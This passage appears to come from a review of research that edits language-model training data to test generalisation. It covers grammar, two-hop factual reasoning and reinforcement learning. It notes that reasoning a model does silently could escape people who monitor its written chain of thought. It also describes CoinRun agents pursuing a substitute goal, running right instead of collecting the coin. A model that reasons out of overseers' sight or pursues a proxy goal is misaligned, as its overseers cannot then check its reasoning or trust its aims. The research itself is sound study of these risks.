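*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) reached a more negative conclusion. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the experiment added made-up words to the training text instead of filtering anything out. If X is such a word, direct evidence might be "X loves herself" and indirect evidence "X helping the child loves herself". "Herself" refers to X in both sentences, but in the second the model has to connect them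 across another noun. The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the filtering studies. A model can learn about a made-up word only from the few sentences that contain it, whereas ordinary English has tens of thousands of phrases related to "a beautiful five days". The made-up word experiments also test whether a model learns a property of a new word, while the filtering studies test whether it accepts a new arrangement of familiar words.

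Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, chose phenomena that linguists have long used to argue for innate knowledge of grammar. According to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, children reliably learn certain rules even though what they hear is compatible with other rules too. They must therefore have some built-in knowledge that guides them to the right one. The benchmark covers four cases:

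- Yes/no questions: "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" is grammatical, but "Did the man who the boy see will leave?" is not.
- Islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't refer into: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself".
- Contraction: "When do you wanna laugh?", but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

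Direct examples, which would show which rule is correct, are very rare. The researchers found that they make up 0.22% of the data for yes/no questions and 0.067% for binding, and that there are none for contraction. They trained transformers, LSTMs and simple word-sequence models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, and varied whether the training data included direct examples. The three smaller sizes are within estimates of what a child hears by the age of five.

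The neural networks generalised above chance from as little as 10 million words, which counts against the claim that only a learner with innate syntax could do so. But they improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew, and neither the amount of text nor the amount of direct evidence could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues also built three kinds of learning bias into the models, which improved the models' grammar in general but not consistently on the four phenomena.

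The 50-million-word and 100-million-word corpora both contain 38 million words of transcribed speech, so all the additional text in the larger corpus is written. A model's progress between these two points on the learning curve may therefore reflect the kind of text as well as the quantity.

### Two theories about "Mom laughed the baby"

These studies are all about how a learner comes to accept a form it hasn't seen, but a learner also has to reject some forms. English speakers can say "Dad boiled some water" as well as "the water is boiling", and children sometimes extend the pattern to sentences like "Mom laughed the baby". They later stop, although adults rarely correct them systematically.

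Linguists have debated two explanations of how children learn that sentences like "Mom laughed the baby" are wrong for about 40 years. According to the first, preemption, a child keeps hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" where "Mom laughed the baby" would have fitted, and concludes that the shorter form must be wrong. According to the second, entrenchment, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", counts as evidence against the missing form, and "made the baby laugh" has no special role.

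Statistical preemption and entrenchment are hard to separate in people because every preemptive use of a verb is also one of its ordinary uses. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, separated them by changing the training text. Their corpus, CHILDES, contains 26 million words of conversations between children and caregivers. "Laugh" occurs 1,781 times as a verb, and 99 of those uses are of the "made the baby laugh" type. One set of models trained without those 99 uses and another without 99 other uses of "laugh", so the verb appeared equally often in the training text of both.

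If preemption is at work, models in the first set should find "Mom laughed the baby" more likely, because they have lost the evidence against it. If only the total number of uses matters, the two sets should not differ. The researchers measured the average loss per word on 100 such sentences for each verb:

$$\ell(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the words of the sentence $s$, and a higher loss means the model assigns the sentence a lower probability. They did this for six verbs (go, laugh, cry, sleep, sneeze and smile), with five seeds for each condition. They first checked that models trained on the whole corpus gave "made the baby laugh" a lower loss than "laughed the baby".

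For single verbs, the effect was generally the opposite of what preemption predicts. For example, removing the "made the baby laugh" uses made "laughed the baby" less likely. When the researchers removed all 7,452 such uses for every verb in the corpus, the effect was in the predicted direction but generally weak.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn that the two forms are similar before, or instead of, learning that they compete. Verbs like "boil" occur in both "boil the water" and "get the water to boil", so a model might infer that a verb used in one form can also appear in the other. "Made the baby laugh" would then be evidence that "laughed the baby" is acceptable.

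Another of their experiments fits this explanation less well. They removed the "made the baby laugh" type only for 174 verbs like "laugh" and kept it for verbs like "boil". The models could still learn from "boil" that the two forms go together, but for most of the six verbs the effect was in the direction of preemption and nearly as large as when they removed every case. The evidence from training is also indirect. When a batch of text contained a use like "made the baby laugh", the probabilities of the two forms tended to rise or fall together, but that could happen just because the test sentences share most of their words.

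There are other reasons to be cautious about the result for single verbs. For "smile", the two corpora differ only in which 15 sentences were removed from each. The statistical model also doesn't account for random variation between training runs, which probably makes its confidence intervals too narrow. The main experiment reduced every verb to its basic form, so "laughed" became "laugh". Without this step, the effects for "sneeze" and "smile" changed direction.

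#### A measure that would have misled

It might seem more natural to measure how strongly a model prefers the correct form to the incorrect one. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* and reported evidence for preemption. Wang and colleagues object that the measure includes the very form that the experiment manipulates. These invented numbers show the problem:

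| | Loss on "laughed the baby" | Loss on "made the baby laugh" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made … laugh" kept | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "Made … laugh" removed | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The difference shrinks only because the model has had less training on the correct form. The change can look like greater tolerance of the wrong form, but the model assigns that form a slightly lower probability than before. When Wang and colleagues used this measure on their own models, it appeared to show preemption for "go", "laugh" and "sneeze".

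#### Exceptions to the passive

Preemption's poor results for single verbs don't establish entrenchment, because the experiment kept the total number of uses the same in both conditions. Leong and Linzen (2026) varied such frequencies in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, a study of verbs that resist the passive, such as "last". "The meeting lasted one hour" is fine, but "one hour was lasted by the meeting" is not.

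The models' judgements largely matched those of English speakers. The researchers then removed, altered or added sentences to test two possible sources of the models' judgements. These were entrenchment, which depends on how often the verb occurs in other constructions, and meaning, in particular how strongly the action affects its object. A meeting that lasts an hour, for example, doesn't affect the hour. Each source contributed separately to the judgements. As Wang and colleagues point out, that study didn't separate preemptive uses from other uses when testing entrenchment, so the two sets of results don't conflict.

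### Did the filter work?

All of these conclusions depend on how accurately the filter removes the construction. A model may appear to generalise when it has seen the construction in examples the filter missed. It may also fail because the filter removed other useful training data.

The most direct way to check the filter is to read a sample of sentences and count its mistakes. Misra and Mahowald compared their filter with a much broader search and found that it caught 17 of 18 genuine examples. Because the sample is small, they also estimated what would happen if the filter had missed as many as 300. They replaced 300 of the normal phrases with scrambled ones and found almost no change in accuracy on either kind. This is reassuring, but the models in this test also saw more than 2,000 normal phrases, which could have weakened the effect of the scrambled ones. Any phrases that the real filter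 missed would not have been outnumbered in this way.

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered much larger corpora, of up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To check the filter, they read 100 candidate sentences for each of two constructions. For sentences like "there are few cars", 93% of the sentences the filter flagged contained the construction, and it found 78% of the real examples. For certain questions with "which", both figures were 62%. Most of the misses came from damaged text that the grammar software couldn't analyse.

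The second check is to train a new model without the deleted sentences. If the original model learned the construction from those sentences, the new one should do worse. The table shows accuracy on minimal pairs before and after filtering (guessing would give 50%).

| Minimal pair | 68 million tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 91.7% → 68.5% | 98.1% → 91.3% |
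| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 58.1% → 61.7% | 75.0% → 49.9% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 34.0% → 18.0% | 86.0% → 54.0% |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 21.8% → 12.6% | 58.7% → 44.5% |

These drops are much larger than the modest effects in Patil and colleagues' study, but the two studies also filtered their data differently. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing words such as "himself" and "anymore". A model that has never seen "himself" cannot know that it goes with "boy", so we can learn little about indirect evidence from its failure. The researchers deliberately chose constructions that a model was unlikely to learn from similar ones.

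The scoring method mattered here as well. The researchers compared the total probabilities of the sentences, which puts the longer sentence at a disadvantage, and "I'm not playing anymore" has an extra word. When they averaged over the length of the sentence, accuracy on these pairs fell only from 99% to 91% at the largest scale. (Averaging has biases of its own, because it depends on how the software splits words into tokens.)

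Retraining on a filtered corpus also can't show why a model still succeeds. After filtering, accuracy on sentences like "there are few cars" was 91.3% at the largest scale. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some examples. At 78% recall, it would have missed more than a fifth of them, which could be a great many sentences in billions of tokens. But the model may also have generalised from other sentences, since the larger corpus contains more indirect evidence. Each condition had only one training run, which adds uncertainty.

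### Tracing a judgement back to training sentences

Influence functions are a third check. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss on a test sentence would change if one training example were missing.

Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The best weights shift at a rate of

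$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ (how that loss changes with each weight of the network) and $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. If $g_q$ is the gradient for a test sentence $q$, the loss on $q$ therefore changes by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\, g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

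A large positive value means that the example helped the model with that sentence.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. The table $H$ is also far too large to compute. For a model with 125 million weights, it would have more than $10^{16}$ entries, so researchers use approximations.

Sindlinger and colleagues used their filtered corpora to evaluate three of these approximations. For each minimal pair that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they ranked training sentences by how much more each supported the grammatical sentence than the ungrammatical one. If an approximation works, sentences containing the deleted construction should rank highest.

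The best approximation, called K-FAC, did fairly well at the largest scale. On average, 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction for "there are few cars", about 50% for both "anymore" and the "which" questions, and 30% for "himself". For "himself", however, an ordinary search for shared words scored 100%. (The methods did worse at tracing facts that the researchers had removed in the same way.)

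Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help because it also links a pronoun to "boy". Influence functions can therefore find both indirect evidence and examples that a filter should have removed, but someone has to read the sentences to tell them apart.

Dai and colleagues used this to find indirect evidence without guessing in advance what it might be. For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, they set aside everything that matched the filter and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then trained new models without those sentences. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

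Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and with all five starting networks. The additional loss had a median of about 12 points and ranged from 3.2 to 44.4. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered it by only 0.3.

This is strong evidence that the influential sentences matter to these models, but it is less certain that all of them are indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed, and a ranking by influence would tend to put the missed examples near the top. The filters are also narrow. For sentences like "the patients who left investigated themselves", one of the supposedly indirect examples is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Many people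 would say that both sentences illustrate the same rule.

Removing the sentences may have lowered scores partly by changing the models' preferences for particular templates rather than their knowledge of grammar. The minimal pairs used to select the sentences came from the same templates as those in the final test, and the largest drops generally occurred for phenomena that the models had barely learned. One exception was a phenomenon involving the word "only". The models originally scored 82% on it, and removing the indirect evidence lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

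### What this leaves open about children

Warstadt and Bowman noted that a model's success doesn't show that children lack innate knowledge of grammar, or that they learn the way the models do.

The amounts of language that children and models receive are less comparable than they look. Misra and Mahowald's corpus contains about as much language as a person might hear in childhood, but their models could train on it up to 20 times. Wang and colleagues' models trained on theirs three times, and their only input was text, whereas a child can often see what is happening when someone speaks. This matters for preemption, which depends on recognising that a speaker could have said "laughed the baby" but chose not to. Yang and colleagues also warn that the tests used with children and models are too different for a direct numerical comparison.

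People may differ from the models on preemption. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Samara and colleagues (2025), in which adults and children learning artificial languages used preemption but not entrenchment. The models showed no clear preemption for single verbs, only a weak effect when the evidence from all verbs was combined. Researchers usually test people for preemption one verb at a time too, so they may have missed a similar effect of other verbs. Wang and colleagues suggest testing for this effect with another artificial language.

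## Invented facts and facts removed from training text

As with grammar, a model may answer a question about facts by reasoning or by repeating what it has read. Asked "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a language model could recall that John Lennon performed the song, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. But many texts mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so the model could also get the answer from those without recalling who performed the song.

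Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes two facts to answer. Combining the facts is the intended rule, and recalling a ready-made answer is the shortcut. If the model writes out its steps (a chain of thought), readers can see Lennon's name appear, but if it has to answer immediately, it is much harder to know what happens. How much a model can reason silently matters for safety, because people who monitor its written reasoning would miss less if it couldn't do much silently.

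One approach is to keep real facts but discard questions that may have been answered in a model's training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues used multi-hop questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and excluded those whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The weakness is that nobody can reliably search all of a large model's training text.

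Invented facts avoid the problem. If researchers make up a person, a spouse and a birthplace, no existing document links the three, and the researchers control every sentence about them that the model is trained on.

### 693 invented couples

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) generated 693 triplets, each containing a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

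The models trained on two-hop questions with answers for 450 of the triplets, which was meant to teach the general skill. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

| | Questions about one fact | Two-hop questions with written steps | Two-hop questions with immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated triplets | Training | Training | Training |
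| 243 held-out triplets | Training | Test | Test |

Each triplet has two single facts, so a demonstrated triplet provides four questions and a held-out one provides two. The researchers phrased every question in 30 ways to help the models learn the facts rather than particular sentences. This makes $30 \times (450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) = 68{,}580$ training examples. The researchers further trained four models on these examples: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o.

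All four learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy can miss partial knowledge, so the researchers also compared losses for the two models where they could measure them. They compared the loss on the correct cities with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. A model with even slight knowledge of the answers would have a lower loss on the correct cities. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

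The written answers serve as a control. They show that the models knew both facts and understood the question, so what the models failed to do was combine the facts without writing out the steps.

### Two attempts to repair the failure

A transformer processes its input layer by layer, in one direction. If it stores "Russ is married to Hay" in a late layer and "Hay was born in Showing" in an early one, it retrieves Hay's name only after passing the layer that stores the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training only the lower layers (0 to 12) of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained the whole network on the two-hop questions, and went through all three stages twice. Accuracy on immediate answers did not improve. They had reason to doubt the explanation from the start, because if facts ended up in random layers, about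 half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance and accuracy would be around 50%.

They also tried to make the network work out the spouse internally. To do this, they added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the answer, $c$ is a small constant, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is low when the activity in one of the middle layers represents the spouse. The networks learned to keep $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ low on the training questions, but not on the held-out couples. As the researchers acknowledge, the method rewards a network only for representing the spouse, not for using that representation to look up a city.

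### Cases in which the models succeed

Balesni and colleagues also found three settings in which these models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, or at least appear to. Without these findings, the earlier results would have looked like good evidence that the models can't.

In one, the two facts about each couple always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. Llama then answered some held-out questions correctly without writing out steps. This is the least convincing of the three because Russ and Showing now appear in the same document, so the model can learn a direct link between them. The researchers themselves suggest this shortcut as an explanation.

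*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to detect when a model has learned only which words occur together. Each of its 20 pairs of invented facts names a country's capital and an animal for which that capital is famous. Such a model will assign the right animal a high probability even in a sentence that denies the fact. Inventing the facts rules out recall from earlier training, but a designer still has to check whether the new training text allows shortcuts like this one.

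In another setting, the researchers did no further training and put the facts in the prompt, shuffling those about the couple in question among facts about ten others. Llama had some success here too. It had not been trained on the facts, so it could not have stored an answer, but it also didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

The strongest evidence comes from tests that mix invented and real facts. For instance, the researchers taught Llama that the favourite programming language of the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, a fact the model could have learned only in its original training. They made 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

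Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers. If it had combined the facts whenever it could recall both, it would have scored about 64%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of those cases.

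Balesni and colleagues may go slightly too far in considering it impossible to beat chance here through shortcuts. One of their examples gives Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess some facts about the country from the name alone. But a surname doesn't help a model guess someone's favourite programming language, and it is hard to see how Llama could have linked this fictional person to the creator of Scala without using Scala.

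The researchers conclude that testing only real facts could make models look better at silent reasoning than they are, because the answers may have appeared in their training text. Using only invented facts avoids this problem but could make models look worse than they are, because a few thousand artificial question-and-answer pairs are a poor imitation of how models normally learn. For example, each held-out spouse appeared in just two facts and never in a two-hop question, while a real person may appear in thousands of different contexts.

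### Why a fact can be known but unusable

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns one representation of Hay as the answer to a question and another as the subject of one. A two-hop question requires the same representation to serve as both. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in a much simpler setting, training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts made of abstract symbols.

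The network saw every single fact. It also saw two-hop examples, but these used only some of the facts, and the rest appeared only on their own. The test consisted of new two-hop combinations:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Also used in two-hop examples | Also used in two-hop examples | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Also used in two-hop examples | Noticeable improvement, later in training |
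| Also used in two-hop examples | Seen only on its own | Near chance throughout |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance throughout |

The difference comes from the second fact. By the fifth layer, the network had usually identified the entity that links the two facts (Lennon, in the example above). To test whether later layers used this information, the researchers replaced the network's representation of that entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the network gave the right answer more often after this replacement. This improvement came first for the kinds of fact on which the network first learned to answer two-hop questions.

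When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could reproduce this conversion almost exactly. If a fact appears only on its own in training, the upper layers therefore never learn to look it up, which they would need to do to answer a two-hop question.

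Two remedies support this account. In the first, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal activity instead of symbols. This substantially improved the results in the bottom two rows without any new two-hop examples. In the second, they shared weights between the top four and bottom four layers and fed the network's final activity back in for a second pass. This looped network could use the same stored facts on both passes, and it learned to answer all four kinds of question.

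The table may also explain the results with invented couples. The held-out couples belong in the bottom row, since neither of their facts appeared in a two-hop question. The mixed questions, such as those about Scala, resemble the second row if the real facts often appeared as a second step in Llama's original training text. This is only a plausible reading, because Llama is far larger than the network in this experiment and nobody knows how each fact appeared in its training text.

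### Two-hop questions after a trillion words of ordinary text

Ordinary text may teach silent reasoning very slowly. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. The test gives the birth years of three people, then states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the second three. All the facts are in the prompt and the names are random, so the model can't answer by recalling its training text.

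Guessing at random among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. With no unrelated text in the prompt, every model stayed within five percentage points of that except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model that could rule out one of the three years and guess between the other two would also score 50%, so even that result is hard to interpret.

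The models could handle the format and the retrieval. They all scored at least 99.1% when the prompt stated the right year directly and contained no unrelated text. Allen-Zhu also got similar results with other wordings and with facts other than birth years.

Llama 3 8B Instruct is about the same size as Allen-Zhu's models but did better than this with invented couples in the prompt. The tasks differed, however, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, whereas Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B was also trained on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu's models.

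The result doesn't mean that transformers of this size lack the capacity. In earlier experiments that Allen-Zhu describes, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned to follow several links in a row when the training data contained plenty of such problems, but a model 80 times as large could barely follow two after reading a trillion tokens of web text. Allen-Zhu concludes that developers should include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining instead of saving them for later stages.

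### Newer models

Recent commercial models do much better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes a test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Gemini 3 Pro normally reasons before it answers, so its scores depend on how completely the tester prevented this.

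Many of these answers are unlikely to come from recall, because hardly anyone has a reason to write about Tesla and radon together. Odd combinations of real facts therefore give some of the protection against recall that invented facts give, while using facts the model learned in the usual way.

*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is another big step up in this kind of reasoning. The author at first suspected that the questions had been in the training data, but largely dropped this idea after testing the model on newly made-up questions. One hypothesis in the post is that looping helps a great deal because a looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Zhang and colleagues found the same advantage in their small looped network.

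Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks. It tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. The length of question that frontier models get right about half the time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. These benchmarks don't separate reasoning from recall as strictly as invented facts do.

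The failure with invented couples is therefore not a general limit on language models. It still shows that a model can learn two facts and be able to combine them in writing, yet be unable to combine them without writing out the steps.

### Removing real facts and training again

Researchers can also start with real facts and delete the evidence for them, as others did with grammatical constructions. The simplest hypothesis is that a model learns that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both names. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this without repeating the whole of training. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the training data and many intermediate versions:

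1. Find facts that the model first got right at a certain point in training and kept getting right afterwards.
2. Go back to the version saved just before that point.
3. In the text that the model read next, replace every document that mentions both parts of one of these facts.
4. Repeat that stretch of training and test the facts again.

They repeated each run five times, because even identical training on several processors gave slightly different results.

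Replacing these documents lowered accuracy on the chosen facts and hardly changed accuracy on other facts. But accuracy on the chosen facts remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* part of a fact completely prevented the model from learning the facts.

That doesn't show that documents with only one of the names teach the fact. The drastic version replaced between 17% and 44% of all documents, compared with at most 4.7% in the milder one, and removed most of the text from which the model could learn anything about Paris and France. If a name is very rare in the training text, a model can fail for that reason alone, just as a grammar model can if its training text never included "himself".

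In the reverse experiment, the researchers moved documents with both names earlier in training. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. For multiple-choice questions that don't reduce to a pair of names, they used a search engine to find the 1,000 most relevant documents per question. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. Always choosing the most common answer would give 25%.

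An obvious explanation for what survived is that the model had already read about the facts before the replaced stretch, which covered only 150 or 500 training steps. To rule out this earlier exposure, Sindlinger and colleagues trained new models from scratch. For each fact that the original model had learned, they deleted every sentence with both names from the training text, as well as sentences with only one of the names, unless that name was very common.

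Accuracy fell surprisingly little. On facts with enough support in the training text, it dropped by 3.7 points from 18.8% for a model trained on a mixed corpus, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% for one trained on Wikipedia. These averages conceal much larger changes in both directions:

| | Mixed corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 601 | 3,221 |
| Known by the original model | about 113 | about 660 |
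| Of these, lost after filtering | 52 | 261 |
| Newly answered after filtering | about 30 | about 160 |

(The approximate numbers follow from the published percentages.) With filtering, the models therefore lost 40% to 46% of the facts they had learned. Some of the gains are a side effect of the multiple-choice test. A model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic, which leaves Prague as the best answer. Other gains could be due to chance.

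The models still reproduced more than half of the known facts, even though their training text supposedly contained no sentence that stated them. The filter may have missed unusual forms of a name, and it left in many sentences that mention common names such as France. A fact can also be stated over two sentences, one of which uses a pronoun instead of the name. Some facts are also easy to infer from others. For example, a model trained on text about hundreds of French towns may well place another town with a French name in France.

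A model trained on several languages might learn a fact deleted from one language by reading it in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment that deletes facts from the Persian part of a training corpus, to test whether a model can recall them in Persian after reading them in English. One version removes only sentences that contain both names in a fact, and a stricter one removes every sentence that mentions the subject. The control removes random sentences but keeps all those that mention any of the names.

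### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed facts from training text in bulk. When a question comes with a passage that contains the answer, a model can take a shortcut by recalling the answer from memory, but this fails if its memory is out of date. They therefore trained language models on text in which a program had replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other things with labels like PERSON184. Each name kept the same label throughout a document, but the labels had no fixed meaning across documents, much like the letters in the algebra experiment. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on the original text.

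| Model with 3 billion parameters | Ordinary text | Text without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Questions from memory (SQuAD) | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| Questions with a passage (SQuAD) | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Detecting unsupported answers (HaluBench) | 67.7% | 75.8% |

The models trained without names also did better when a search engine supplied the passages, which were sometimes incomplete or irrelevant, and they declined to answer more often. Other ways of damaging the training text, such as hiding random words or shuffling the names, brought only marginal improvements, so it is unlikely that just any disruption would have had the same effect.

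The collapse in recall is less informative than it looks, because the researchers also replaced names with labels in the test questions and put the real names back in the answers afterwards. If they did this for the questions from memory, as their description implies, the model had to name the capital of an unspecified country, which is impossible whatever it knew. The labels may also make passages easier to read, since they mark every name and show whether it belongs to a person or a place. However, Cohen and colleagues report that the trends held when they varied the use of labels during testing, which is evidence that the labels are not the whole explanation.

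The removal was also incomplete, since the program missed about 13% of the names in a sample of 50 documents. The researchers expect most of these to be rare names that account for little of the knowledge in the corpus. They also point out that a text can identify someone without naming them, for instance by mentioning the 44th president of the world's most powerful country.

### Text from before a discovery, and text without consciousness

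Two other proposals take the same approach but are more ambitious. One is to train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. A model that had read nothing written after 1904 could not have read Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. If it produced the theory, we could rule out recall, as with invented facts.

The filter would have to be far more accurate than those above, because a single modern footnote in a reprinted book could reveal the answer. The questions could also leak the theory, since someone who knows it can easily hint at it by asking about the right puzzle. Success would be a matter of degree, because Hendrik Lorentz had published much of the mathematics by 1904 and the model would have plenty of indirect evidence. Failure would be even harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than modern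 models train on.

The other proposal concerns consciousness. Language models can describe inner experiences fluently, but imitation is enough to explain this, because their training text contains many such descriptions by people. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed testing an AI system that has had no chance to learn about consciousness from people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested a version for language models in which researchers would remove every mention of consciousness from the training text, then describe the idea to the model and see whether the model recognises it from its own case.

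The text to delete is much harder to identify here than with Paris and France. Removing the word "consciousness" would leave novels, diaries and everyday remarks about pain, dreams and what things feel like. A model could piece the idea together from these, just as models learned to accept "a beautiful five days" without having seen the construction. Deleting all such text would remove much of what people write about themselves, and the model might then lack the words to understand the question. Its failure to recognise the description would be weak evidence that it lacks experiences, as Llama's failure on Russ and Hay was weak evidence that it couldn't combine facts. Recognising the description would be evidence against simple copying, but the model could still have inferred what a person would answer.

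## Reinforcement learning with the shortcut no longer rewarded

In the experiments so far, networks learned from examples that existed before training started. In reinforcement learning, a network called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called a reward. The training algorithm then makes the agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward.

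A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training examples as it acts, so researchers can't edit them in advance. Researchers instead control the environments and the reward rule, which together serve as the dataset. In this setting, a shortcut is a substitute goal that earns the same reward as the intended goal during training but not elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin on the far right. A program generates the levels, so there can be as many as needed. Only reaching the coin earns a reward.

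When the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because the agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal.

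The share of coins collected would partly hide this failure. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.5%.

During training the coin also lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" was a third possible goal. Langosco and colleagues tested for it by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward had learned a different substitute for the coin, the wall. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference to those values.

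The researchers then trained new agents with the coin at a random place in some of the levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and randomising more reduced it further. Randomising 2% changes the rewards very little, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into many of the moved ones. If it gets 55.5% of them, as the baseline did, going right fails in only about 0.9% of all training levels. Going for the coin works in every level, so even this small difference in reward favours it.

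After this change, the shortcut occasionally lost the agent reward, but it was still possible. A designer could make "go right" impossible by always putting the coin to the left of the start, but then "go left" would be the new shortcut. More generally, if a shortcut never works in training, the agent never has to choose between a working shortcut and the intended goal, so we cannot predict what it will do when the shortcut becomes available. Levels in which the shortcut and the intended goal conflict train the agent to make that choice.

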